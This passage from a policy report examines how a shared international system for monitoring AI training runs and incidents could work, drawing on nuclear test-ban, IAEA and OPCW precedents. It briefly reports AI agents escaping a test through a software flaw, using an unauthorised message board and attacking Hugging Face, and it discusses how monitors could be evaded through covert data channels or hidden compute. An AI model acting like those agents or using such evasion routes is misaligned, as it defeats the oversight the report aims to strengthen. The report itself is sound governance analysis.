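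A standard form could fix some of these problems. The OECD published one, its common reporting framework, in February 2025. Its fields cover what happened and when, how severe the harm was, who suffered it, and details of the AI system such as its data and task. Elmgren and Koh name the framework as one possible basis for the US–China notifications, along with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, and a classification of harms from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

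Using the framework's existing form would save the two governments a good deal of negotiation, even though China is not a member of the OECD. It would also make their reports comparable. But the reports could still be incomplete, because the framework does not oblige developers to fill in the form or governments to pass it on, and it includes no automatic measurements.

The G7 scheme collects reports directly from companies. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima Process. Since 2025 developers have been able to answer a long questionnaire about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft took part in the first round, but no Chinese frontier developer did.

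The questions are about policies. A company explains how it tests its models, protects their weights and handles incidents, and is expected to update its answers each year. The scheme collects nothing continuously. A government could learn from the answers that OpenAI had a procedure for handling incidents, but not that the company's agents had started using an unauthorised message board in May. Equal access is easy to provide because the reports contain little that a company would mind a rival reading.

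The institutes know more. Some, particularly the British and American ones, test models before release and so see things that few other governments do. Their network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

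Members have used the network mainly to learn how to test models in the same way. In a joint test published in July 2025, several institutes examined how AI agents handled sensitive information, fraud and hacking tasks, and found that small differences in the test's design could change the results. A shared monitoring system would need common testing methods. Seismologists can compare readings from Norway and Australia because they have calibrated their instruments and agreed on a scale for magnitude.

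Members of the network do not have equal access to what the others know. Developers usually share unreleased models with an institute under an agreement with that institute alone, so British testers cannot freely share their findings with Kenya. Most countries, including China, are outside the network. The network's joint tests are separate projects run months apart, and its founding statement did not require members to report incidents.

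Australia and the United States both belonged to the network when the OpenAI agent entered the Medicare system. A warning from one institute to the other would have been an obvious use of the network. To make such warnings routine, the American institute would need the right to receive OpenAI's incident reports and permission to send them abroad.

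## Can the data be pooled without leaking secrets or creating a target?

Even if the law let governments send each other AI records, many would hesitate, because a record that reassures one reader could help another steal a model or attack a data centre. The test-ban system seldom has this problem. A seismic station records ground movements, mostly from earthquakes, and its recordings reveal almost nothing about the host country. Even a recording of a nuclear test does not show how to build a bomb.

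Each government names the people who may use test-ban data, and outside scientists have to apply for access. The data also contain a few minor commercial secrets. For example, radionuclide stations sometimes pick up xenon from factories that make medical isotopes, which can show when a factory is operating. But giving the data to one more country does little harm, so the treaty can offer them to every member.

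An AI record describes the business of the company that supplies it, and the harm grows with each new reader.

### What one training-run record reveals

Suppose Developer B from the earlier examples files a notice of a training run. It will use 25,000 H100 chips at a named site, starting on 4 March and lasting 116 days, and the training text will be 15 trillion tokens long. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

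The notice leaves out the size of the model, but a competitor could estimate it. At typical speeds, those chips would perform about 10^26 FLOP in 116 days. Training a model of the usual design takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so:

parameters ≈ 10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 trillion

For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the result is the number used per token. Either way, the competitor could estimate what the model will cost to run and how low Developer B could set its prices. If the notice also gave the true FLOP count, the competitor could work out how efficiently Developer B's software uses its chips, which may be a more valuable secret.

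| Field | A rival company learns | A rival state learns | An attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 H100 chips | The budget, about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour | How much compute the country can give one project | Which hardware flaws to look for |
| Site | Which landlord and power supplier Developer B depends on | Where to point satellites and recruit informants | Which building and substation to hit |
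| Start on 4 March | Roughly which methods Developer B had ready by then | How recently the project began | When to start looking for a way in |
| 116 days | The likely launch date | How long it has to respond | When the finished model will be on the site's computers |
| 15 trillion tokens | The model's approximate size and running cost | Whether the project needs more text than the public web offers | Whether it could slip in harmful text unnoticed |

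A series of notices would reveal more. Daley (2026) points out in the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative* that even summary figures can show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that chip failures can show how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts could combine the figures with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. Data suppliers also have to consider what a future AI system might infer from the stored copies.

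### Reporting a weakness before anyone has repaired it

An incident report can do more immediate damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test through a previously unknown flaw in a software service. If OpenAI had noticed at once and sent a full report to every government before anyone had repaired the flaw, every government would have learned of a flaw it could still exploit.

A rival company that received the report could check whether it used the same service, which is a good reason to share such reports. But it could also tell OpenAI's customers about the problem. A rival state's cybersecurity agency could protect its own networks while its intelligence agency used the flaw to break into OpenAI's, or saved it for later. A criminal with a leaked copy would have instructions for breaking into OpenAI and perhaps many other companies that used the service.

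Leaving technical details out of the shared data may no longer be enough to protect against attackers. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting on ways to check AI systems, Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious weaknesses, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker with a similar model might need only the name of the affected program to find the weakness.

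The risk of a leak depends heavily on the number of recipients. If each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a report, independently of the others, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 10 per cent with ten recipients and 85 per cent with 188, the number of states that have signed the test-ban treaty.

Spies might also go directly to the body that holds the reports. In April 2018, Dutch intelligence officers caught four Russian agents who had parked beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague with equipment for hacking its wireless network. AI companies are vulnerable too, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

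### Why an honest state might refuse inspectors

Secrecy became a problem in the test-ban talks when negotiators turned to inspections. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have provided reassurance, but they could also have spied. In early 1963, according to Daley, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

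Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom reach arms agreements partly because monitoring can expose them to attack. Arms races are expensive, so both sides should prefer an agreement. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why they fail to reach one, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors look everywhere. But an inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side could exploit what it learns.

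Coe and Vaynman express the first of these conditions mathematically. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, cheating does not pay if:

[p + d × (1 − p)] × value of the deal ≥ p × gain from arming − cost of trying

Here *p* is the chance that a secret weapons project succeeds in a given period. Once it succeeds, everyone knows about it. If it has not yet succeeded, monitors detect it with probability *d*. The value of the deal is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war.

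Suppose the deal is worth 10 units, the gain from arming is 40, trying uses up 1, and the project has a 20 per cent chance of success. Monitors then have to detect the project at least 62.5 per cent of the time. If the gain from arming were only 30, 37.5 per cent would be enough. But if monitoring that reliable would also reveal enough to make an attack tempting, no level of monitoring would be acceptable to both sides.

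After the Gulf War, Iraq suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, the agency that had hidden the programmes was also responsible for Saddam Hussein's personal security, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors could not inspect either without learning how to reach him. He had reason to fear this, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

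The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty was more successful because its negotiators asked for less. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The final treaty allowed much narrower access. At the Soviet factory the Americans monitored, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

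Daley applies the argument to AI. The same cluster of chips might serve customers, scientists, spies and soldiers, so a monitor who wanted only to check the size of a training run could discover which sites do secret government work and how quickly the state can mobilise its compute. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study the same problem in other technologies with civilian uses. Daley cites their contrast between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He places AI clusters between the two.

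He fears a cycle in which a state that worries about spying releases less data, the gaps give opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more access, and those demands make the state worry more. Better AI would help analysts find violations, but also help them extract secrets from the same data.

His main remedy is to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected state check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government. The missile sensor is an encouraging precedent, but it had to detect only one simple fact. Daley's proposal also assumes that both countries want early warning of each other's progress. A country that expected a permanent advantage from being first would have little reason to warn the other.

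### Would a registry be a list of targets?

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Two were in the United Arab Emirates and one was in Bahrain. The attack cut power to the buildings, and their fire suppression systems caused water damage. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* describes the strikes as the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud company. Iranian state media said the Bahrain site had supported American military and intelligence operations.

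Iran found these sites without an international registry. Anyone can already look up many of the largest AI data centres in Epoch AI's public database, so a list of their locations would add little danger. The danger is greater if the list also shows which building is training an important model, when the run will finish, and where the transformers and cooling equipment are. Brookings notes that disabling one of these components can take a large cluster offline.

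*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how a state might use such information. Its spies would first gather details about a rival's AI projects. Insiders could then tamper with the model or its training data, or hackers could quietly degrade its training so that the finished model performed poorly. In an extreme case, the state might threaten the rival's other assets. The paper also notes that data centres above ground cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles.

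*AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares data centres with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their silos under the 1991 START treaty, and agreed not to publish them. Both could already see the silos by satellite, and both had missile submarines that would survive an attack on the silos. A country with most of its AI chips at three or four sites has no similar reserve to fall back on if those sites are attacked.

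Terrorists and saboteurs are a separate concern because they may lack their own satellites and analysts. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) predicts that data centres will become more attractive targets as government agencies and infrastructure operators rely more on AI.

Sharing data could also prevent some attacks. A government that wrongly believed a rival was about to complete a decisive model might call off a sabotage operation after seeing reliable evidence that the training run was small. But evidence of a large run might lead the government to attack sooner. Members could limit this danger by sharing each site's approximate capacity but not its floor plans, power connections or current projects.

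### How the IAEA and the OPCW keep secrets

The IAEA protects secrets by telling most states very little. Its standard inspection agreement forbids it to pass what it learns about a country to other governments. It can give specific information to its governing board when the board needs it, and to staff who need it for their work. It may publish summaries of a country's nuclear material only if the board decides to and the country agrees. A state can keep particularly sensitive designs on its own premises, where inspectors can examine them but not take them away.

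The OPCW shares more data, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention routinely receive one another's declarations, but they must protect any confidential information in them. The organisation classifies confidential information at three levels. Its staff sign secrecy agreements that apply for five years after they leave, and a special commission handles disputes over leaks. When inspectors analyse a sample at a chemical plant, they can set the instrument to report only the chemicals the treaty covers, so it does not reveal the plant's other products.

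For AI, the OPCW is probably the more useful model, because it has to protect private companies' secrets while keeping many governments informed. A chemical declaration can give the quantity of a substance without revealing how a company makes it, and an AI declaration could give a developer's total FLOP without revealing its code. But there are only a few frontier developers, so even the total alone may reveal a lot about one of them.

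### Sharing less, or sharing later

The simplest protection is to make the figures less precise. Members might learn that country A carried out two runs between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in the second quarter, but not who ran them or where. This would protect commercial secrets, unless country A had only one large developer. It would also prevent members from comparing the runs with a particular site's capacity or electricity use.

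Coarse measurements can allow a great deal of cheating. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements of Nvidia's older A100 chips to calculate how much computing an operator could hide from an auditor who saw only power readings. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden computing equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. An operator who kept energy use at the declared level could still hide at least 41 per cent.

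Further restrictions, such as letting the auditor re-run the declared work, lowered the limit to 5.9 per cent. If that figure applied to the 30,000-chip site in the earlier examples, the operator could still hide about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in 96 days, six times the upper limit in MIRI's draft agreement.

Delaying disclosure protects a secret until it is out of date. Security researchers routinely give a software company time, often 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish the details. A monitoring body could likewise tell members at once that an incident had happened and describe the flaw once it was repaired. Delay works less well for training runs. If members learned of Developer B's run 90 days after it began, only 26 days of training would remain. Daley thinks a report of a prohibited run provides information but no warning if it arrives after somebody has copied the finished model.

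A third possibility is to send all members a short notice and show the full report only to a small group of security-cleared experts. This lowers the risk of a leak, but everyone else has to trust the experts. Countries with frontier developers would probably insist on places in the group, and could then learn about one another while other members received only the notices.

### Checking data without taking them away

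Inspectors can also examine records at the data centre and leave without copies. Only their conclusions would go to other countries. The outside investigators of the July attack worked roughly this way at OpenAI's offices. The drawback is that members could not repeat the analysis.

A hash commitment prevents a company from changing its records before the inspectors arrive. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, like the fingerprints used in attestation, and nobody can practically work back from it to the file. The method has four steps:

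1. A device calculates hashes of the data entering and leaving the data centre.
2. The monitoring body receives the hashes, and the developer keeps the data.
3. Later, the monitoring body picks some hashes at random and asks to have the data behind them checked.
4. The developer puts those data into a secure computer, which confirms that they match the hashes and checks whether the work followed the rules. Only the result comes out.

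A company has to add a long random number to a simple record before hashing it. Otherwise, if the record contained only the company's number of chips, a rival could hash every number up to a million and see which one matched.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that collects the hashes. An optical splitter gives the developer a copy of everything sent to the monitoring body, so the developer can confirm that only hashes leave. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

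The design has a serious gap because a dishonest operator could hide data in tiny variations in a model's answers. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could send out 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The device also would not detect a secret data centre. So far it exists only as a design and a software simulation, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

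### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one for claims about a finished language model. The auditor first chooses how to measure the model, and the developer commits to the model's exact parameters. The auditor chooses the test questions only after that, so the developer cannot prepare the model for them. The developer runs the test and produces a mathematical proof of the score, which the auditor can check without seeing the parameters.

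For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. But the proof shows only how the model performs, not how much compute went into training it or whether the developer has another model.

Proving that a developer carried out the training as claimed is much harder. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a small image-recognition model. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

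Secure enclaves are closer to practical use. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read what is inside. Two organisations first use attestation to check what software the enclave is running. If both approve the software, they upload their data and receive only the agreed result.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) reported the first test of this kind to combine a developer's proprietary model with another organisation's secret questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran in an enclave on an H100 chip, and the evaluators' questions covered subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Google did not see the questions, and the evaluators did not get the model. An earlier trial, in 2024, used the much older GPT-2 and five sample questions.

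The 2026 test still required considerable trust, because the evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code reviews were a bigger obstacle than the extra computing. Larger models would also need many enclaves working together.

A monitoring body could use an enclave to add up companies' figures. Five developers might each enter their monthly chip-hours, and the enclave would release only the total. This would hide each company's figure from the others, unless four of them shared their figures and subtracted them from the total to find the fifth.

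Rival governments would find it hardest to agree on the hardware, since neither is likely to trust the other's chip makers. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that rivals should stop trying to build a chip they both trust. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades on this problem and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

It proposes instead that each side bring its own computer to a guarded facility, where the two computers process the same data and compare results. Simple optical parts, which both sides can take apart, would control what information leaves. The facility could be at the developer's own site, so that no secrets would have to cross a border. Baker and colleagues also list small clusters that both sides can guard as something researchers still need to build.

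The laboratory that the IAEA and Japanese inspectors share at Japan's Rokkasho nuclear reprocessing plant is a partial precedent. But inspectors there measure nuclear material, while an AI facility would need to protect data that a visitor could carry away on a memory stick.

### Could every country still have equal access?

| Protection | Use so far | What every member could receive |
|---|---|---|
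| Coarser figures | Routine in official statistics | The same approximate totals |
| Delay | Routine for software flaws | The full record, after the danger or secret has passed |
| Tiers of access | Used by the OPCW | A short notice |
| Inspection without copying | Used for decades by the IAEA and OPCW | The inspectors' findings |
| Hash commitments | Common in software, untested for a whole data centre | All the hashes and the results of random checks |
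| Zero-knowledge proofs | Used in cryptocurrencies, experimental for large AI models | A proof that each member can check |
| Secure enclaves | Common in cloud computing, small trials for AI testing | The agreed result |
| Jointly run facility | Used for nuclear samples, untested for AI | The results of the checks |

Most of these protections would let a monitoring body send the same information to every member. But that information would mostly be answers to questions somebody else had chosen, whereas members of the test-ban treaty receive the measurements themselves and can analyse them in ways nobody planned.

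Equal access to coarse data would also help some countries much more than others. A country with satellites and a large intelligence service could combine an approximate national total with its own information and identify the data centre, while a country without them would know only the total. Making the data coarser to limit what the first country could learn would leave the second with even less.

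Hash commitments could give small countries a real part in the checking. Every member could hold a copy of the hashes and choose some records to check. If each of 188 members chose 17 at random, there would be 3,196 checks, almost exactly the number in Cankaya and colleagues' example. Countries wouldn't need to see each other's secrets, and no small group could steer the checks away from an awkward record.

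## Should the body pass on data without judging it?

If one of those random checks found a false record, somebody would have to decide whether the company had made a clerical error or was hiding a training run. A body modelled on the test-ban system would send the finding to all its members without saying whether anyone had broken a rule. This practice, called neutral distribution here, suits nuclear tests well. AI data need more interpretation, which makes it harder to separate the technical work from the judging.

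### What the test-ban negotiators disagreed about

The countries that negotiated the test ban in Geneva agreed that governments should judge whether a state had broken it, because that judgment is political as well as technical. They disagreed about how much help the data centre should give, according to *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), an account by Acronym, a disarmament group that followed the talks.

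The United States wanted the centre only to process, compress and distribute the data. It feared that if the centre analysed events, it would take over the states' job. Most non-aligned countries wanted the centre to do the analysis, since few of them could do it themselves. Germany agreed with them, arguing that it would be absurd for every state to pay for the same expertise. Ralph Alewine, the American who led the consultations on the centre, set out three options.

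| Option | What the centre would do | Data sent to each state per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send the data without a standard filter | 50–100 megabytes |
| 2 | Filter events by standard criteria | 50–100 megabytes |
| 3 | Also have experts try to identify the remaining events | 5–10 megabytes |

Option 1 was the cheapest for the organisation but the most expensive for countries that needed help.

The final treaty is close to option 2, with part of option 3 available on request. A state can ask the centre's experts to help identify the source of a particular event, and can give them its own data. Under the protocol published by the CTBTO, the result counts as the product of the state that asked, but every member can see it. Poorer countries can therefore get expert help without the centre issuing a conclusion of its own.

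This arrangement made the treaty easier for rivals to accept. The United States could keep using its own intelligence to judge other countries. China disliked that, but its ambassador, Sha Zukang, called the international network "relatively objective and just", according to Acronym's *The Treaty Provisions*. He might have viewed the network less favourably if its staff had been able to accuse China of a violation.

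It also means that no vote can stop any state from seeing the data, though the Executive Council can still refuse to approve an inspection.

However, governments can quote a neutral statement as if it were a verdict. China's ambassador did this when he cited the organisation's first statement to reject the American accusation of February 2026.

### A question before an accusation

A state that sees something suspicious in the data can ask for an explanation before it requests an inspection. The treaty calls this consultation and clarification. According to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), the state can do any of the following:

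- Ask the other state directly, which then has 48 hours to reply.
- Ask the head of the organisation for any relevant information the secretariat has.
- Ask the Executive Council to get an answer. The council has 24 hours to forward the question, the other state has 48 hours to reply, and the council has another 24 hours to pass on the reply. It must tell all members about both the question and the answer.

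If the answer is unsatisfactory, the state that asked the question can ask the council to seek a better answer, and can then call for a meeting at which the council may recommend action. Each of these steps depends on that state, and the secretariat does not rule on whether the answer is true.

Nobody has used the clarification procedure, because the treaty is not in force. Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, report that officials began drafting guidelines for it in 2002 and shelved them a year later. India, Israel and Pakistan had wanted clarification to be compulsory before the council considered an inspection. Other negotiators worried that this would give a cheating state time to let the evidence disappear. Under the compromise, states should try clarification first "whenever possible", but they could easily disagree about when it is possible.

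States have used a similar procedure under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2003 Britain told the other members that it had settled some of its doubts by questioning states privately, and that some states had corrected their declarations as a result. Public disputes have gone worse. After somebody poisoned Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England with the nerve agent Novichok in 2018, Britain asked Russia for an explanation through diplomatic channels. Russia replied that it had declared and destroyed all its chemical weapons, and complained that Britain had not used the formal procedure. The convention's members never resolved the matter, and Britain turned to sanctions and expulsions. Chalmers and Wingo conclude that building confidence behind the scenes is easier than resolving concerns in public.

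A right to ask questions would be useful in AI monitoring because many suspicious readings have innocent explanations. If a site kept 25,000 chips busy without declaring a training run, its operator could probably show within 48 hours that the chips were serving customers. A state that was hiding a run would lie, so questions are most useful when whoever asked can check the answer against a meter or a log.

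### Physics and definitions

Experts from rival countries can usually agree on where an explosion happened. An explosion sends out fast waves and slower ones. At distances of several hundred kilometres, the fast waves travel at about 8 kilometres a second and the slower ones at about 4.5, so the gap between their arrivals gives the distance:

distance ≈ gap in seconds × (8 × 4.5) ÷ (8 − 4.5) ≈ gap × 10.3 kilometres

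A gap of 60 seconds between the arrival of the P and S seismic waves puts the explosion about 620 kilometres from the station, and distances from three stations are enough to locate it on a map. Experts in Oslo, Beijing and Nairobi may argue over the details, but they use the same physics and can check each other's work.

For AI, even a perfect measurement may not settle whether a developer has crossed a compute threshold. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to have an older model write some of the training text. If the older model's work counts, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above a threshold of 10^26. If it doesn't, the developer is 20% below the threshold. Somebody has to write a rule for what counts, and whoever writes it makes part of the judgment before any data arrive.

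Definitions matter even more for incidents. California's definition did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, so an international body using it could have been neutral and still told its members nothing about the most important AI incident of the year. A broader category, such as every case in which an AI agent enters an outside computer without permission, would leave more of the judging to the members, but it would also bring in many trivial cases.

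The data centre in Vienna has a milder version of this problem, because somebody had to choose the criteria it uses to screen out natural events. Under the treaty, the members approve the criteria, the unfiltered data stays available, and each state can apply its own criteria too. An AI body could copy all of this. A government that cared about break-ins that hurt nobody could then set its own filter to include them, but it would still miss any event that the developer never reported.

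### An alarm that is usually wrong

Even with a clear rule and a good instrument, most alarms could be false. Suppose 20 of 4,000 monitored sites are breaking a rule, and the alarm goes off at 95 per cent of those sites but also at 5 per cent of the rest. That would produce 19 correct alarms and 199 false ones.

| | Breaking the rule | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 19 | 199 | 218 |
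| No alarm | 1 | 3,781 | 3,782 |
| Total | 20 | 3,980 | 4,000 |

The chance that a flagged site is guilty is:

19 ÷ 218 ≈ 9%

The alarm raises the chance that a site is cheating from 0.5 to 9 per cent. The chance stays low because honest sites are so much more common that they still produce most of the alarms. A minister who hears that the alarm is "95 per cent accurate" could easily think the chance is 95 per cent.

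A second alarm based on a different kind of evidence would help a great deal. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 64 per cent of the sites that set off both would be guilty. Reducing the first alarm's false alarms to 0.1 per cent of honest sites would also help. About 83 per cent of the sites it flagged would then be guilty, even without a second alarm.

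The 1-in-200 figure is an opinion about how honest people are, and governments will hold different opinions about different countries. Here is how three states might interpret the same alarm at the same site.

| State | Chance of a breach, before the alarm | After the alarm | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally of the host country | 1 in 2,000 | 1% | Asks privately, if at all |
| Country with no special information | 1 in 200 | 9% | Waits for more data |
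| Rival whose spies have reported a secret project | 1 in 10 | 68% | Demands an inspection |

All three have done the arithmetic correctly. Even states that agree on the odds may disagree about what to do. If the chance of a breach is 9 per cent, an accusation is worthwhile only if missing a real breach would be more than about ten times as bad as accusing an honest country. A government that fears a catastrophe from AI may think missing a breach is a thousand times as bad, while one that depends on trade with the host country may not.

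This is a good reason for the monitoring body not to announce verdicts. To reach a verdict, it would have to decide how far to trust each of its members, and countries that disliked the answer might stop supplying data. But it would be irresponsible to send out 218 alarms with no explanation. The body should at least publish the alarm's error rates, and could show what the alarm implies under several starting assumptions, as the table does. Governments could then use the row that matches their own assumption.

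### Bodies that do more than report

Some governments would want more than the data. The monitoring body could also rate each site as low, medium or high risk, which would help countries with no AI experts. But a rating depends on an opinion about the host country's honesty, and it would give companies and governments a strong reason to lobby the people who set it. If the body did publish ratings, it should explain them in enough detail for members to redo the calculation.

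The case for a body that can order a pause, as in MIRI's draft agreement, is mostly about speed. Suppose a member state uses the test-ban treaty's 96-hour procedure to ask about a suspicious cluster of 25,000 chips. In that time the cluster could perform:

10^19 FLOP per second × 345,600 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is more than three times the draft's upper limit, so a forbidden run could finish before the answer arrived. But it is only about 3.5 per cent of a run of 10^26 FLOP. A treaty with a high threshold can therefore leave time for questions, while one with a very low threshold may need somebody with the power to stop the chips before asking any.

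Acting quickly would mean that most pauses hit honest sites. If every alarm in the example led to a four-day pause at a site of 25,000 chips, each pause would cost $4.8 million at $2 per chip-hour. The 199 mistaken pauses would cost about $950 million, or $50 million for each breach caught. That is cheap if a breach could lead to a disaster, but very expensive if most breaches are missing paperwork.

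The power to pause might also be weakest against the United States and China, where it mattered most, because MIRI's draft would let both countries veto the technical body's decisions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent.

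With automatic triggers, as in the Uppsala proposal, no country has to accuse another. The test-ban negotiators considered something similar. The United States wanted inspections to go ahead unless the Executive Council voted to stop them. France suggested using this rule only for requests that used the international network's data, and requiring a vote of approval for requests based solely on national intelligence. China insisted that every inspection needed approval and said it could not sign otherwise. The Americans had to give way, and they would probably face the same argument in talks about AI.

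With a fixed trigger, a cheat also knows what level to stay below. In the test-ban talks, the United States and others defended the use of national intelligence partly because a cheat could work out what the known monitoring network would miss, but not what foreign spies might learn.

An alarm might be more acceptable if it triggered a question instead of an inspection. In the example, 218 sites would each have 48 hours to explain their readings, and nobody need feel singled out because the same reading would always lead to the same question. If nine in ten honest sites could prove their innocence and no cheats could fake an answer, about 20 honest sites and 19 cheats would remain. Inspectors visiting those sites would find a breach about half the time, instead of one time in eleven.

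### The UN's scientific panel

A separate group of scientists could interpret the data instead. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created such a group for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from a list the secretary-general drew up, according to the UN.

Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). They write an annual report and shorter briefs, meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Their mandate excludes military AI. The same exclusion would be awkward for a monitoring system because a data centre can serve soldiers and civilians.

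The panel's first report, published on 1 July 2026, covered seven broad subjects, including AI science, the economy, security and human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act. Tanner and colleagues explain that the panel's two leaders still declined to recommend policies, because they thought doing so would politicise its work on evidence. The American negotiators had a similar worry about the data centre in Vienna.

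A brief that followed in September is closer to the kind of analysis a monitoring system would need. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* examines the attack on Hugging Face. It makes no recommendations and doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, but it does draw conclusions about what the attack meant. The panel found that AI agents had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, all in a real system. Its press release added that the traditional model of safeguarding AI "is unravelling".

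A government could reasonably disagree with that last statement. The panel takes no position on what governments should do, but it does judge how dangerous the situation is. The Vienna centre, by contrast, would not publish an opinion on whether the nuclear test ban was failing.

The panel works too slowly to warn anyone about a particular event. Its brief appeared more than two months after Hugging Face announced the attack, and drew on what the two companies and the outside investigators had already published. The brief notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every new pattern. A shared data system could give the panel regular records from many countries. The panel could then write about patterns, while the data centre stayed out of arguments about what they meant.

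Tanner and colleagues list an article in which Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and others argue that the first report does not establish that the panel is independent. The panel's remit also lasts only three years, so the governments whose companies it writes about will have a say in whether it continues.

### Separating data, findings and verdicts

The best arrangement for AI is probably a body that states technical findings but takes no position on guilt. The test-ban negotiators faced this choice when they discussed inspection reports. A report could contain only data, add a technical statement on what the data looked like, or also draw a conclusion. According to Acronym, most countries preferred the second option, because raw data alone would be unhelpful and drawing a conclusion was not the inspectors' job. For an AI data centre, the division might look like this.

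| Layer | Example | Who provides it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The site drew 42 megawatts for 96 days. Its meter worked 99 per cent of the time. | Instruments, through the data centre | At once |
| Technical finding | The power pattern fits a training run of 0.8 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The method wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest sites. | The centre's experts | Within days |
| Verdict | Country A broke the limit. | Each state, or a council of states | When they choose |

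The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons worked in roughly this way after the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020. It confirmed that the poison was a Novichok agent but could not say whether the Russian state was responsible. Forty-five countries then put formal questions to Russia, which responded by disputing that the poison was Novichok. The technical finding did not end the dispute, but it meant that Russia had to contest a laboratory result as well as its rivals' accusations.

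Giving the body the power to judge would not necessarily make it faster. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria had used chemical weapons in 2017, but its members did not suspend Syria's rights until 2021. By contrast, the test-ban system's data centre in Vienna sent out its first analysis of North Korea's 2017 test in about an hour. Agreeing on guilt takes time, and the victim of an AI attack needs the data long before then.

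Companies and governments would have less reason to try to control a body that gave no verdicts, but they could still influence what data it collected and how it defined an incident. The test-ban treaty forbids the organisation's staff to take instructions from any government or other outside source, and limits its head to two four-year terms. An AI body would also need strict rules about its staff's previous and future jobs, because many of its experts would come from the developers they were monitoring and might hope to go back.

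Countries with few experts would still be at a disadvantage. A provision in the test-ban protocol could help them, and it may suit AI better than it suits seismology. A state can give the Vienna centre its own software, and the centre will run it on the data free of charge. An equivalent centre for AI could run such software on records too secret to share and return only the answer. A small country could borrow a program from a university or an ally to investigate a question that nobody at the centre had thought of. The centre would first have to check each program to make sure that the answer would not reveal secret information.

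## Could such a system start without a treaty, and who would join?

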